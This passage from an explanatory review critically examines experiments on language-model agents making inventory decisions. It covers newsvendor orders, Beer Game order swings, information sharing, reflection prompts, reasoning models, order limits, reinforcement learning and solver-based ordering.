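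(The swap also removes the objection that agents held too little stock for overestimated demand to explain their order swings, as Zhao and colleagues claim it does. With the columns swapped, agents held between 1.6 and 2.9 periods of demand.)

*A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm* reports that sharing information substantially reduced the amplification of orders among agents told to avoid risk. These agents also tended to maximise their inventory. An agent with a very large stock has little need to react to each change in demand, so its orders can be steady even though its storage costs are high.

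### A central coordinator

To measure the effect on cost, Long and colleagues added a coordinator that could see the whole supply chain and chose what to pass on to the four agents, which still placed their own orders. When the coordinator passed on only the current week's customer demand, total costs fell by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B.

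Qwen's saving, the smallest of these, may be noise. If its costs varied between runs as much as they did in the team's 25-week game, the difference between two 30-run averages has a standard error of about 7%, as large as the saving itself. The standard errors for GPT-5 mini and Llama are about 12% and 13%, so even their savings are not far outside what chance could produce. Sharing customer demand clearly helped the weakest model but may not have helped the strongest.

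The coordinator then added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied. GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 69% compared with no sharing, to roughly 2,200, which is below the student teams' mean but above their median. The more advanced models did worse with this added information than with current demand alone. Data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often increased the order swings.

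Long and colleagues conclude that extra information distracts advanced models. This may be true, but they also changed the kind of information. An analysis of volatility could lead an agent to hold more safety stock or revise its target more often, and either would disturb the stages above it. Giving agents an equally long but irrelevant text would help distinguish distraction from a reaction to the content.

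Each agent in Amar's games could post a short public message every period and chose what to share. Depending on the model, 59% to 72% of messages appeared to share orders, stock or forecasts. Order swings remained large, but Amar ran no games without the message board, so the swings might have been even larger without it. A comparison would need many repetitions, because the swings changed so much when Amar reran identical games.

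The table compares the experiments that did vary what agents could see.

| Experiment | What agents shared | Models | Order swings | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stock and goods on order, all stages | 11 conversational models | Lower for two, higher for several | Not part of the test |
| Jiang and colleagues, full sharing | Stock and backlog, all stages | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Lower for all | 9–27% lower |
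| Jiang and colleagues, paired sharing | Information within one pair, or across the chain | DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.1 8B | Lower for all | Not given |
| Zhao and colleagues | Information about partners | Five models, including Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o | Much lower for Qwen, near zero for GPT-4o | Not split by sharing |
| Long and colleagues | Current customer demand | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen-3 4B | Not given for demand alone | 7–38% lower |

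Only two of the five experiments compare costs, and both found savings. Sharing stock data came with lower costs in Jiang and colleagues' experiment but often made order swings worse in Long and colleagues' experiment. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### A shared warning that may be wrong

Joo and colleagues used models from 2026 and gave all four stages of a supply chain the same warning that a typhoon might close the importer's port for three days. They found that even accurate information can raise a chain's costs when every agent acts on it.

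On day 11, the warning put the chance of closure at 50%. On day 15, an update raised it to 70% or lowered it to 30%, and these probabilities were correct. If the port closed, it did so on day 17. Orders took four days to arrive, so the importer could get extra units in before a closure only by ordering them on day 11 or 12.

The importer would lose about 12 units of supply in a closure, so with a 50% chance of closure the expected loss is 6 units. Joo and colleagues added different amounts of extra stock to a standard restocking rule and tested each version on 1,000 sequences of demand. In the best version, only the importer raised its target, by half the expected loss, or 3 units at first. This lowered the chain's average cost by about 6, out of roughly 600 to 700.

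When all four stages raised their targets by the full expected loss, average cost rose by 63. The retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer just before the importer needed it. No amount of extra stock lowered costs when all four stages added it.

The models mostly joined in. The table shows how many extra units they ordered from day 11 to day 15 in cases where the update raised the chance of closure. The last column averages over all possible outcomes and uses the same 10 demand sequences for every chain.

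| Chain | Extra units, all stages | Extra units, retailer and wholesaler | Change in average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restocking rule, importer adds the expected loss | 14 | 0 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 13 | 2 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 26 | 8 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 16 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33 | 12 | +169 |

The port does not supply the retailer or the wholesaler directly, and every prompt showed the port's place in the chain. On day 11, a Sonnet retailer still recommended "ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer". This is sensible for a shop considered alone, but when the wholesaler reasons the same way, both buffers come out of the stock the importer needs.

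The cost increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, because there were only 10 sequences of demand. Opus and Sonnet paid more on all 10. False alarms caused 83% of Terra's loss and 90% of Sol's, but only about half of the loss for Opus and Sonnet. Even when the port closed, the warning did not lower the average cost of any model's chain.

The models ordered more when the update raised the risk than when it lowered it. But they had already ordered most of their extra stock and couldn't cancel it. When the update lowered the risk, the restocking rule ordered about 2 units fewer than normal, while Sonnet's chain still ordered about 5 more than normal.

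Ordering too much explains most of Opus's loss but not Sonnet's. Restocking rules lost only 23 to 37 when they ordered as much extra as Sonnet. Sonnet placed 27% of its extra orders on the first two days, compared with 38% to 51% for the other models. The Sonnet wholesaler also kept ordering more while the port was closed. When the warning proved right, the Sonnet importer's backlog over the whole run was three times as large as without a warning.

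The restocking rule suggests that sending the warning only to the importer could help, though Joo and colleagues did not try this with the models. The retailer and wholesaler would then have no reason to build up stock before the port closed. This would probably help Opus more than Sonnet, whose importer might still order at the wrong time.

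## What asking a model to reflect changes

If an agent already has the price, the cost and the demand distribution but still orders the wrong quantity, changing its instructions might help, but sharing information can't. Researchers have tried several kinds of instruction and often call them all reflection, but some give the model much more help than others.

| Instruction | Possible wording for the wodget task | What it adds |
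| --- | --- | --- |
| Think slowly | Take your time and consider this decision carefully. | Nothing about the problem |
| Show the steps | Work through your reasoning, then give your order. | Room for a written calculation |
| Beware of a named bias | Buyers tend to order too close to average demand. Avoid this. | The likely direction of the error |
| Use this formula | Order the quantity at which F(q) = (p − c)/p. | The method |

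A prompt that tells a model to think slowly or watch for a bias is a reflection prompt in the strict sense, whereas one that supplies the formula comes closer to doing the hard part of the task for the model.

Asking for the steps can help because a conversational model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. If the model has already written that the ratio is 0.75 and that 0.75 × 300 is 225, it can use that result when it states the order. An explanation written after the order comes too late to change it.

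### Reflection in people

Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, published in 2005, consists of three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

Brent Moritz, Arthur Hill and Karen Donohue reported in 2013 that people who scored higher on this test ordered better in the newsvendor task and chased demand less. In 2015, Arunachalam Narayanan and Moritz reported a similar link in the Beer Game.

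These findings are correlations, though, so they don't show that telling everyone else to slow down would help. People who score well also tend to be good with numbers, and they may order well because they can do the calculation. Even teaching the method isn't always enough, since the class that explained the best order to Schweitzer and Cachon's students made no visible difference.

### A prompt for slow thinking

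Zhao and colleagues wrote a prompt to imitate the slow, deliberate thinking that Kahneman called System 2. With this prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B's anchor factor fell from 0.7 to 0.255 under profit wording and from 0.74 to 0.245 under cost wording.

For the high-margin wodget, where the best order is 225 units, these factors correspond to orders rising from about 173 to 206 under profit wording and from about 170 to 207 under cost wording. Qwen would then give up about 7 francs of expected profit a round instead of 55 to 62.

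This is a large effect for a change of prompt, and probably not just noise. If orders vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 30 units, the difference between two 20-round averages has a standard error of about 9 units, and these averages rose by the equivalent of 33 and 37 units. But this calculation assumes the rounds are independent. If each order anchors the next, orders in a single run could settle at a high number by chance, and we would need many runs to know how often that happens.

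The more serious problem is that the results cover only the high-margin product. A prompt that made Qwen order 33 more units of every product would produce the same improvement on that one. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the same model ordered about 150 units of the low-margin wodget, when the best order was 75. Ordering another 33 would lose about 120 francs a round, far more than the 48 francs gained on the high-margin product.

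It's also unclear which part of the prompt caused the effect. Asking a model to think deliberately tends to produce a longer reply, with more room for arithmetic, so asking it to show its steps might have worked as well. A control prompt could ask for an equally long reply about something irrelevant to the order, such as the product's history.

The remaining factor of about 0.25 has two possible explanations. Qwen may have calculated 225 in about two thirds of the rounds and ordered as before in the rest, or it may have ordered about 19 units too few in every round. In the first case, the prompt made the model calculate more often. In the second, it may only have made the model adjust further from the average. The individual orders would show which happened.

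### Supplying the formula

Liu and colleagues tested the formula in Experiment 2. They used the prompt from Experiment 1 but also told the model it had already learned about the newsvendor problem, gave it the equation for the best order, and explained how to calculate F for the given distribution.

The prompts in both experiments asked for a detailed explanation, so the models that barely responded to cost in Experiment 1 were already giving reasons for their orders. Giving reasons did not fix the problem, possibly because the prompt asked for the order quantity before the reasoning behind it. Another possible reason is that each new prompt included the previous order but not the reasoning that led to it. A model that worked out the right quantity in one round had to work it out again in the next, with its old order in view.

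Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o became almost perfectly rational once it had the formula. Their evidence from Experiment 2 is that the size of its error hardly changed over the rounds. This doesn't show that the error was small, since a buyer who ordered 150 every time would also have a constant error. In Experiment 1, with bell-shaped demand, GPT-4o's error on the low-margin product grew by less than 0.01 units a round, yet its average order was 41 units too high.

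The average orders from Experiment 3, which also supplied the formula, are better evidence. With uniform demand between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o was within about one unit of the best order for both products. The table gives the results for bell-shaped demand over the same range. The best order is harder to calculate in that case because it requires a quantile of the normal distribution.

| Buyer | Order at cost 3 (best: 1,084) | Order at cost 9 (best: 1,017) | Anchor factors |
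| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1,070 | 1,025 | 0.43 and 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 1,084 | 1,017 | 0.01 and −0.01 |
| LLaMA-8B | 1,017 | 1,024 | 2.00 and 0.21 |

GPT-4o again ordered almost exactly the right amounts. GPT-4's factors were higher than under uniform demand, where they were about 0.18 and 0.06, so it did worse when the calculation was harder. LLaMA-8B ordered slightly less of the product it should have ordered more of. (All of these runs also removed the possibility of losing money, so the formula may not deserve all the credit.)

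### A wrong ratio or too much thinking

Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's remaining errors to overthinking, in which the model calculates the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. Their main example is the reply from Experiment 2 in which GPT-4 calculated an order of 225 units and then lowered it to 210.

If the reply belongs to the low-margin condition, as reported, the right answer was 75. GPT-4 could have reached 225 by dividing the cost by the price (9/12) instead of the margin by the price. In that case, the wrong ratio added 150 units to the order and the supposed overthinking removed 15. Cutting the order from 225 units to 210 reduces the average loss on this product from about 337 francs a round to about 252.

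The reply may instead come from the high-margin condition, where 225 is correct. Ordering 210 would then reduce expected profit by about 4.5 francs a round, or less than half a percent, so the adjustment either helped or did almost no harm in this example. GPT-4 may well have overridden correct answers elsewhere, but if its calculation was wrong here, a prompt telling it to trust that calculation would have made the order worse.

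The feedback may also have misled the models. One sample prompt from Experiment 2 describes a round in which the model ordered 120 units at 9 francs each, demand was 85, and the profit was 255 francs. That figure leaves out the 315 francs spent on the 35 unsold units, so the correct result is a loss of 60 francs.

This mistake may appear only in the example. But if it was also in the program during the experiment, the models were told that leftovers were free, which would encourage larger orders. That could help explain why GPT-4's error on the low-margin product kept growing even with the formula in the prompt. Liu and colleagues have published their code, so this should be easy to check.

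The formula did not help when the models couldn't evaluate it. For lognormal demand, the prompt gave an approximate mean and described the distribution's shape but did not specify the distribution exactly. GPT-4's answers noted the missing information and were hypothetical, while LLaMA-8B wrongly treated demand as normally distributed. Liu and colleagues left the lognormal results out of their numerical analysis.

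### Asking for the reasoning first

Zhang and colleagues put the reasoning before the decision. They added "Explain your reasoning process first" to the prompts for their nine operations experiments and ran them on LLaMA-70B, a conversational model, at several temperatures. (Luise Ge and colleagues have also found that asking conversational models for an explanation changes their choices between gambles.)

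But Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to behave like people, so they counted the added sentence as a success if it brought the model's choices closer to people's. They measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the model's choices would have to move to match the distribution of people's choices.

At a temperature of 1.0, the added sentence reduced this distance in 17 of the 24 conditions, often only slightly, and increased it in the other seven. Those seven included both newsvendor conditions, where the distance rose from 34 to 46 units for the high-margin product and from 27 to 31 for the low-margin one. At temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, however, the distance fell for both products, so the sentence had no consistent effect in the newsvendor conditions.

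More importantly, these distances don't measure whether the orders improved. The best order for the low-margin product is always 75 units, but people in the 2021 replication averaged 131 to 135, so a buyer who made no errors would have a distance of at least 56 from them. LLaMA-70B's distance was 27 without the added sentence, so a prompt that completely removed its bias would increase the distance.

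The dice task, where the best order is 10.5, is more useful for judging decision quality. In this task, the added sentence moved LLaMA-70B's average orders closer to 10.5 under both payment schemes and reduced the difference between the schemes by about two thirds.

Zhang and colleagues also report that LLaMA-70B's stated reasons changed when it was asked to reflect. It more consistently discussed the financing, the uncertainty of demand and the effect on profit before choosing an order, whereas without the request it often adjusted its order to recent outcomes.

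So reasoning first may have reduced both demand chasing and sensitivity to wording in this task. But the best order in this task equals average demand, so a stronger pull toward the average would have improved the orders in the same way. Running the same test on the two wodget products would show whether the improvement came from better calculation or from a stronger pull toward the average.

A further experiment suggests that a model's written steps affect its decision. Zhang and colleagues had the model reason in stages, such as analysing demand and comparing costs. They then replaced one stage with a statement that its information was unknown and asked the model to decide again. This often changed how closely the decisions resembled people's, although the stages that had this effect differed between experiments. A model's explanation may still misdescribe how it reached its order, particularly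 when it gives the explanation afterwards.

### Warnings about bias

Telling a model to avoid bias has had very uneven results outside inventory tasks. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, three conversational models from 2024. They sorted the biases into four families and wrote a different instruction for each. The table shows changes in percentage points, and positive values are improvements. The first three families are measured by accuracy, and the last by how little an option's position affects the choice.

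| Family of biases | Example | Added instruction | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement | An anecdote shifts a probability estimate | Think carefully and use only objective facts | −4.4 |
| Information processing | The model prefers whichever answer it reads first | The order is random, so judge only the content | −1.1 |
| Social | A stereotype fills a gap in the facts | Avoid stereotypes and answer "unknown" if unsure | +5.9 |
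| Response | The model picks the first option in a survey | The options are in random order | +40.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that prompts reduce some families of bias but worsen judgement biases, the family closest to ordering decisions. However, the prompts for judgement biases made a general request to think carefully, while those for the other families warned about a specific influence. The poor result may therefore be due to the vague instruction rather than to judgement biases being harder to correct.

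The large improvement for response biases may not come from the warning either. In Huang and colleagues' example, the version with the warning also shuffles the options. Suppose a model always predicts that living standards will get better, and this is the first of three options in the original question. The model picks the first option every time before the shuffle but only a third of the time afterwards, although its opinion hasn't changed and it may have ignored the warning.

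The judgement results are also hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues score an answer as correct if it matches the one the model gives when the detail that is supposed to bias it is left out. In one scenario, a marketing manager estimates whether a line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The added detail is that a competitor has just launched a similar line and increased its market share by 25%.

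A careful manager might reasonably become more optimistic after learning this. A model that follows the instruction to rely on objective facts might do the same, and the benchmark would count that as bias.

The effect of reflection varied widely within the judgement family, so an overall average would hide both gains and losses. Accuracy on framing rose from 17.7% to 24.3%. On mental accounting, which means treating money differently according to how one labels it, accuracy fell from 33.4% to 16.8%. On questions about giving too much weight to immediate rewards, it fell from 42.8% to 21.8%.

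The advice experiment with the startup question is a cleaner test of a specific warning. Telling the models to ignore positive or negative phrasing reduced the rate of changed recommendations by a third, much less than rewriting the question in a standard form did.

### Steering the model from inside

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model as it runs. They first wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. In one judgement prompt, they wrote that similar past cases were reliable guides to future performance, and in its partner, they wrote that they were not.

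For each pair, they recorded the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each of its layers. Averaging the differences between the two prompts gives a direction, v, for each family of biases. When the model later answers a question, a program replaces the activations h at one layer with

h′ = h − s × v,

where s sets the strength of the change. The effect should be a bit like adding the warning to every question without writing it down.

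At the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Huang and colleagues chose those settings from 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model, using 100 questions per family, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

Steering had very different side effects on the two models. Across 25 other benchmarks, Llama lost less than one percentage point on average. Qwen lost 19 points when steered against judgement biases and 11 when steered against information-processing biases.

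It is also doubtful that the method removes particular biases. Random directions reduced bias too, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family worked about as well on the others. Much of the reduction might therefore come from disturbing the model generally, which would also fit Qwen's losses on unrelated tasks.

Steering requires access to the model's internals, so users can't apply it to models they reach only through a company's interface. Huang and colleagues also didn't test it on stock orders, so a model might become less biased on their questions and still order 175 units when it should order 75.

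### When reflection can work

Reflection is most likely to help when a model can work out the best answer but does so only if the prompt leads it there. GPT-4o seems to be such a model. Feng and colleagues' GPT-4o agents ordered close to the best quantity without the formula, so the formula in Experiment 2 may have prompted the model to use a method it could already apply. If so, a short instruction to find the critical ratio first might have worked just as well.

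LLaMA-8B seems different because it had the formula and still failed. Telling it to think for longer would give it more chances both to calculate and to make a mistake.

A company could check which case applies before adding a reflection prompt. It could start a new conversation with no past rounds, give the model the price, cost and demand distribution, and ask for the order that maximises expected profit. It would need to repeat this several times at both a high and a low margin. If the model answers correctly in this test but not in the repeated task, something about the history or the prompt is causing the errors, and asking for the calculation each round may help. If it also fails this test, a general request to think harder is unlikely to be enough.

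In the Beer Game, the model also needs the right records, because it can't follow an instruction to count goods on their way if it doesn't know how many it has ordered. According to Long and colleagues, Boussioux and colleagues studied reasoning prompts in this game in 2025. Long and colleagues treat prompt design as one of four ways to improve agents, and the choice of model as the most important. Their best arrangement cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams, but it combined better prompts with shared data and limits on orders, so we can't tell how much the prompts contributed.

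Some framing problems have no single best answer. In the 600-lives problem, careful reasoning can show that both options save 200 people on average, but not which one to choose. A model could reflect well and still choose differently under the two wordings, unless it also noticed that they described the same options and applied the same attitude to risk in both.

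## Models trained to reason, order limits and outside calculation

A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks it to reflect. If conversational models order badly because they skip the calculation, reasoning models should do better. The most direct comparison of the two types used gambles rather than stock orders.

### Choices between gambles

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Each pair had a gain version and a loss version, in which the chooser loses the amounts instead of winning them.

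| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 with a 33% chance | 96 with a 34% chance | 33 | 32.64 |
| 5,000 with an 80% chance | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 7 with a 10% chance | 4 with a 20% chance | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Someone who cares only about the average should choose A, A and B with gains, and B, B and A with losses.

The researchers either stated the odds or showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. They also swapped the order of the options. Some prompts asked only for the choice, while others also asked for a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. This made 324 questions per model, and the researchers asked each one ten times.

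Ge and colleagues then measured how closely each model followed a chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 1 for three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were below 0.5 for the four models the paper classes as conversational, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the higher average. None of the seven models chose much like people. The closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

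The prompts didn't tell the models to maximise anything, so a low correlation isn't necessarily a mistake. Plenty of careful people would take a certain 3,500 over an 80% chance of 5,000. The result shows that reasoning models choose by average payoff when nobody gives them a goal. That suits a shop that wants the highest expected profit, but it may not suit someone asking about their savings.

The comparison also gave reasoning models more opportunity to calculate than conversational models. A conversational model that must reply with only "A" or "B" can't write out any working, but a reasoning model can do so before it replies. The other two prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, which suggests that the choice still came first. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare explaining before choosing with explaining afterwards. Asking for a one-sentence explanation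 moved most conversational models closer to the average-payoff chooser, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. A fairer test would let the conversational models calculate before choosing.

### What counts as consistent

Ge and colleagues report that conversational models were far more sensitive to gain and loss framing than people, while reasoning models were hardly sensitive at all. But their test differs from the 600-lives problem, in which both wordings describe the same outcomes. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, and the test expects a consistent chooser to switch options between them. The score is

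1 − average of |P(A with gains) − (1 − P(A with losses))|,

where P is the share of replies that choose the option. For the pair with the certain 3,500, it works out as follows.

| Chooser | With gains | With losses | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes by the average | Gamble | Certain loss | 1 |
| Follows the pattern in prospect theory | Certain gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Always prefers certainty | Certain gain | Certain loss | 0 |
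| Tosses a coin | Either | Either | 1 |

So gambling only when facing losses, the typical human pattern, counts as perfectly consistent, while a steady preference for certainty counts as completely inconsistent. GPT-4 mostly showed this preference when Chen and colleagues gave it plain gambles.

Pooling also improves the human score. The researchers treated all 360 people as a single chooser, and a group that splits evenly under both versions scores 1 even if many of its members are inconsistent. People's choices between losses were close to random, according to a model the researchers fitted. The human score is therefore weak evidence that people are less swayed by wording than conversational models are.

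The correlations between reasoning models and the average-payoff chooser support the models' high scores. But wording can still affect these models' choices when no calculation settles the answer. It affected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when they gave advice, and o3 in Payne's military stories.

### Stated odds and past outcomes

An ordering agent often has to work from past demand without being told the odds. People choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they are told them, a difference psychologists call the description–experience gap. Ge and colleagues tested models for a related gap between reading the odds and reading a list of past payoffs. Their models received the whole list at once, whereas Horowitz and Plonsky's agents made 100 choices and received the results one by one.

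With the lists, every leading model chose less like the average-payoff chooser. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. The length of the lists was probably not the cause, because many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

The two formats pose slightly different problems, though. In the first pair, the stated averages differ by only 0.36, whereas the averages of two 20-payoff lists typically differ by about 12. Nearly half the time, the option that is worse in the long run has the higher list average, and someone who reads the lists correctly should then choose it. The benchmark presumably uses the averages of the payoffs shown, since GPT-5.1 could not otherwise have matched it so closely.

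These larger differences make the better option easier to spot, which may be why people followed the average more closely with lists than with stated odds. But the conversational models did worse with lists, most likely because they didn't add up the payoffs. A program could calculate the two averages and put them in the prompt.

### Mathematical training or more working

Companies rarely reveal how they train their models, so Ge and colleagues also compared open models that come in conversational and reasoning versions. They fitted a parameter for how reliably each model picks the option it values more. A value near 0 means almost random choice, and 1,000 was the maximum. The table gives the values for losses.

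| Model family | Stated odds, conversational | Stated odds, reasoning | Lists, conversational | Lists, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 403 | 2.45 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | 1,000 | 2.84 | 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 121 | 1,000 | 1.29 | 466 |

They conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two types. That fits the results for stated odds. With lists, however, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 was no more reliable than the conversational one, while the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 and Olmo, which write out much longer working, were far more reliable.

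The Olmo pair also suggests that mathematical training isn't enough, and that a model may also need to work through the problem each time. The developers built the conversational version from a checkpoint that had already been through the first stage of reasoning training, then trained it further to answer directly. Most of the advantage seems to have disappeared during that later training.

Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect from the later stages of training and suspect that the first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, matters most. This may be true for stated odds, but with lists, the reliability of the small Olmo thinking model rose from about 11 to 824 during the second stage, which trains on preferences between answers.

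These results all come from three pairs of gambles. The reported p-values for the split between the two types are below 0.001, but they only account for random variation in the answers to these gambles. They don't show whether other gambles would give the same split. The fitted parameters also depend heavily on the version of prospect theory used. One version gave people a risk parameter of 0.04, which means extreme risk aversion, and another gave 0.87, which is close to neutral, although both fitted the choices about equally well.

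The gambles are also much easier than most ordering problems. Each has at most two outcomes, so finding the average takes one multiplication. A newsvendor has to calculate a quantile of demand from a price, a cost and a demand distribution, and a Beer Game player has to track several weeks of deliveries.

### The response to cost in newer models

Ge and colleagues tested no models released after November 2025. Researchers have since tested 2026 models in the Beer Game and on differently worded requests for advice, but the newsvendor results cover models only up to 2025. Whether a current reasoning model would respond properly to the cost of a wodget remains an open question.

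The closest evidence comes from *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, which tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini on ordering problems with critical ratios of 50%, 80% and 95%. A seller should hold more stock when the ratio is higher, so the researchers measured the share of periods that ended with stock left over. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash and a standard restocking formula.

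| Who sets the order | Ratio 50% | Ratio 80% | Ratio 95% | Rise, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | 47% | 53% | 60% | 13 |
| Formula, with the model's forecasts | 59% | 64% | 69% | 11 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's order | 67% | 71% | 74% | 7 |
| Model alone | 74% | 75% | 76% | 3 |

These shares should match the critical ratios when deliveries are immediate and the demand distribution is known and stable. Many of the problems had delivery delays or changing demand, so even the formula's shares were far from those ratios.

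Gemini 3 Flash on its own had stock left over in about three quarters of periods whatever the ratio, much as GPT-4's wodget orders barely responded to the cost. The share of periods with leftover stock rose with the ratio by 4 points for GPT-5 Mini and 8 points for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5 Mini is a reasoning model, so training to reason doesn't guarantee that a model will adjust its orders to the margin. These shares also depend on forecasts and deliveries, so they can't be converted into anchor factors.

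### Limits on what an agent can order

A company can also restrict a model's orders without changing the model. Long and colleagues gave each Beer Game agent a fixed budget, and the program blocked any order that the agent couldn't afford. Total costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The standard deviation of Llama's costs between runs also fell, from 46% to 37% of the average.

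For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports a saving of 3% in one place and 22% in another. The two figures may come from games of different lengths. With 30 runs per condition, noise could easily explain a saving of 3% but not one of 22%.

In the later tests, the limit was twice the total customer demand for the game. With the classic demand pattern, customers buy 184 units over 25 weeks, so an agent that paid 1 per unit could spend 368, enough for a single order of 300 units. The limit therefore works more like a budget that an agent can use up than a cap on each order.

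A real company would have to guess this limit, because it doesn't know next year's demand. If the limit is too low, an agent can't respond to a real increase. After a permanent rise in customer demand, a large one-off order can be right, even though it looks just like a panic order. The game also ends at a fixed point, so an agent that has used up its allowance by the last few weeks loses little, because new orders would arrive too late to matter. A shop that stays open would run out of stock.

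Limits prevent the worst orders but don't improve the others. Repeated sampling is meant to make every order more stable, but taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers did not remove the large differences between runs. A vote on quantities can be unstable. If a model orders 8 units 26% of the time, 16 units 24% of the time and other amounts less often, 16 will beat 8 in nearly 40% of votes with 100 answers. The median should be steadier, but Long and colleagues got similar results with it, so unstable votes can't fully explain the differences between runs. Voting also requires paying for up to 100 answers per order.

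### Training on simulated supply chains

The largest improvement came from changing the model itself. Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many decisions and a program makes the successful ones more likely. They had the model play a batch of complete games at all four stages. For each order, the program added up the costs that the stage paid from that week to the end of the game. It then compared this total with the average for the same stage and week across the batch:

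advantage = (average cost − cost in this game) / standard deviation across the batch.

Training made an order more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Each version of the model was then tested in 30 runs of the 25-week game.

| Version of Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Standard deviation, as share of average | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
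| Untrained, with a budget limit | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| Trained, no limit | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training cut the average cost by 40% and halved the relative variation between runs. Adding an order limit to the trained model brought only a small further improvement.

Some evidence also suggests that what the model learned applies beyond the training games. Demand in those games varied around a fixed average, whereas demand in the test made the classic permanent jump from 4 to 8. But the test covered only this one pattern, and the comparison included student teams but no ordinary restocking rule. A simple rule might have done as well without any training.

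Long and colleagues attribute the success to feedback on the cost of the whole chain, but their results suggest a different explanation. Rewards based on each stage's own cost worked better than rewards based on the whole chain's cost, and produced the figures above. When they instead trained a separate model for each stage, also on its own cost, the chain did worse than with the untrained model.

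All four stages shared one model in the successful case but not in the failed one, and this was the main difference between them. The shared model learned from four times as many orders, and each stage trained alongside partners that were learning the same habits. Either could explain the result. In practice, a company would still need cost records from every stage, or a good simulation of them. It would also need access to the model's weights, which rules out models it can reach only through a provider's interface.

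### Leaving the calculation to a solver

If models go wrong when they turn a margin into an order quantity, a program can do that calculation while the model handles the conversation. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, built such a system for small businesses. GPT-5-mini asks the user questions until it has filled in a table with the demand distribution, the delivery time, the costs and any limits. A program then searches for a good ordering policy, and another model explains the policy to the user.

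They compared this approach with GPT-4o working alone in 70 invented businesses. A small model trained on 1,184 replies from 66 people who had played store managers simulated the owners. The solver's policies cost 32% less on average and were cheaper in 68 of the 70 cases. In one conversation, GPT-4o acknowledged that the shop could hold at most 80 units, then advised restocking to 80 whenever stock fell to 89 or below.

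Duan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the exact parameters instead of having it get them from a conversation. It stopped giving impossible advice in the case with the 80-unit limit, but did no better across all 70 cases (p = 0.66). Its main problem was therefore not misunderstanding the owner, just as GPT-4's main problem in the wodget task was not a lack of information.

They also argue that larger models won't close this gap, but a test of GPT-4o without tools can't establish that. Their claim that the solver's advantage grows with delivery time is also uncertain. The saving was 27% with one-day deliveries (15 cases) and 34% with seven-day deliveries (11 cases), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

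Using a solver adds a risk, because it gives an exact answer to the problem as the model describes it, even if the description is wrong. If the model records the unit cost of the low-margin wodget as 3 francs instead of 9, the solver will order 225 units instead of 75 and lose about 337 francs a round on average. GPT-4's own average order of 175 loses about 88.

Less obvious mistakes are also possible. One simulated owner first said that customers who found the shelf empty were lost, and later that some would wait. The system detected the contradiction and prompted the owner to clarify. If the owner had given the same wrong answer both times, there would have been no contradiction to detect. None of the experiment's three conditions gave the solver the true parameters, so the cost of such misunderstandings is unknown.

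### Writing an ordering rule once

A model can also write the ordering rule as a program, which then places every order without it. For wodgets, the rule needs only one line:

order = 300 × (price − cost) / price.

This program can't chase demand or react to the wording of a goal, and it always gives the same order when given the same numbers. The model can make a mistake only when it writes the rule, and anyone can catch that mistake by testing the rule at a high and a low margin.

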